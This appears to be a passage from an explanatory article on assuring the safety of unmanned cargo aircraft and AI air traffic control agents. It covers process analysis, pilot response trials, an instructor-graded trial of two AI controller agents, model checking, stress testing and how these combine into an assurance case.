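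Many of the remedies end with the safety pilot taking control. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the usual approach in aviation, where current assurance relies on handing authority from an automatic function to a person. When an unmanned cargo aircraft loses its link, nobody can take over. An analyst who reuses the study's list therefore has to replace each "return control to the pilot" with a manoeuvre the aircraft can do alone, such as a level turn, and then analyse that manoeuvre for unsafe commands too.

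The analysis gives no probabilities, and its completeness depends on the people who do it. It also produces requirements but does not show that the aircraft meets them.

### Testing what the models assume about people

A model can easily include a requirement that the pilot answer every warning, but only a trial with people can show how often pilots do. Suppose sixteen remote pilots each fly eight simulated encounters and none of the 128 responses is late. If the responses are independent, the true rate of late responses is below about 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The responses probably aren't independent, since a pilot who is slow once is likely to be slow again, so the real uncertainty is larger. A trial of this size can support a claim that pilots usually respond in time, but it is too small to support claims about a failure that occurs once in a million encounters.

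People can also judge what a numerical test leaves out. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which instructors evaluated two AI agents on exercises from the basic course that NATS, the British air traffic company, gives to new controllers. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, plans each aircraft's route with an optimisation algorithm. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that it had not seen before, and a certified assessor used the instructors' reports to decide the final grades.

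| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agents Falcon and Hawk both maintained the required separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet between aircraft in their exercises, but Hawk's reports listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller could let an aircraft climb through another's altitude and plan to turn it away in time, or could stop the climb 1,000 feet below. Both plans keep the aircraft apart if the later instruction gets through, but only the second does so if an unmanned aircraft loses its link during the climb.

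A search for near-collisions would have found none for either agent in these exercises. But the instructors noticed a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm, and their written comments were specific enough for the developers to act on. In January the assessor criticized Hawk for short-term plans and missed exit altitudes. The developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts and positioned aircraft earlier, and in August it met every exit altitude.

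The grades are fairly consistent but not precise. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some completed by human trainees and some by the agents. The average correlation between instructors' grades was 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement in ranking), which is far above chance. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. But each assessment has only three exercises, so an agent could still have weaknesses that those exercises don't reveal.

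The trial also left out communication and human factors. The agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so no pilot could mishear one, and no human controller had to share authority with an agent. The trial compared the agents' skills with those of trainees, but it didn't test whether a controller would notice an agent's mistake in time. Testing that needs a different trial, with controllers as the subjects.

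### Combining the results into a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Alves and colleagues propose using one to combine simulation with model checking, and Hobbs and colleagues planned to build one from their list of unsafe commands.

For the unmanned cargo aircraft, one of the smaller claims might be that the onboard automation always starts its escape with at least 23 seconds left if the conflict is still unresolved. Process analysis shows that a notice from the ground station could delay the escape, so a requirement is added that no notice may delay it after a certain time. A model checker can then prove that this rule works for every order of messages. Combinatorial tests run the real software on the real computer, and a stress test searches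 for delays and aircraft movements that defeat it. Trials with remote pilots show how often they would wrongly cancel the escape.

| Method | Assumption it leaves | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Process analysis | The analysts thought of every important conflict, and the aircraft meets the requirements | Stress testing for surprises; model checking and tests for the requirements |
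| Model checking | The model matches the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot | Simulation, flight tests and human trials |
| Combinatorial testing | No fault needs more factors than the tests cover, or a factor missing from the list | Stress testing; process analysis |
| Adaptive stress testing | The simulator allows the real causes of failure and gives them realistic probabilities | Flight records and human trials |
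| Human trials | People behave in service as they did in the trial | Records of actual flights |

The assumptions behind a proof have to match what tests measure. Suppose a model checker's proof assumes that a message crosses the link in at most 0.25 seconds, but a flight test measures 0.4. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the aircraft. The engineers must either repeat it with a longer delay or make the link faster. An assurance case helps because it records which claims depend on the 0.25-second limit.

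The order of the work affects how much effort it takes. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, suggest proving the decision-making software first, then running large numbers of random simulations with simple aircraft models, and finally using detailed models to refine the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each stage can then concentrate on the difficult cases from the previous stage. They think it unlikely that a regulator will ever certify an unmanned aircraft on virtual evidence, but expect that evidence to direct flight tests towards the greatest risks.

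Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a model. If the model checker and the stress test both use a model in which pilots always follow advisories, a second favourable result adds no evidence about what happens when pilots don't. Engineers also cannot multiply the methods' separate chances of missing a fault to get the chance that all of them miss it, because a shared assumption can make them all miss the same fault. At least one source of evidence, such as radar records of what pilots actually did, must not depend on the shared assumption.

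The aircraft can check some assumptions during the flight. If the proof holds only for message delays up to 0.25 seconds, the onboard software can measure the delay and treat the link as lost when it exceeds that limit. The remote pilot then loses authority earlier than necessary on some flights, but the aircraft doesn't rely on the proof when it no longer holds. A pilot's understanding of the traffic is much harder to measure in flight, so a claim that depends on it needs a fallback that works when the pilot is wrong.
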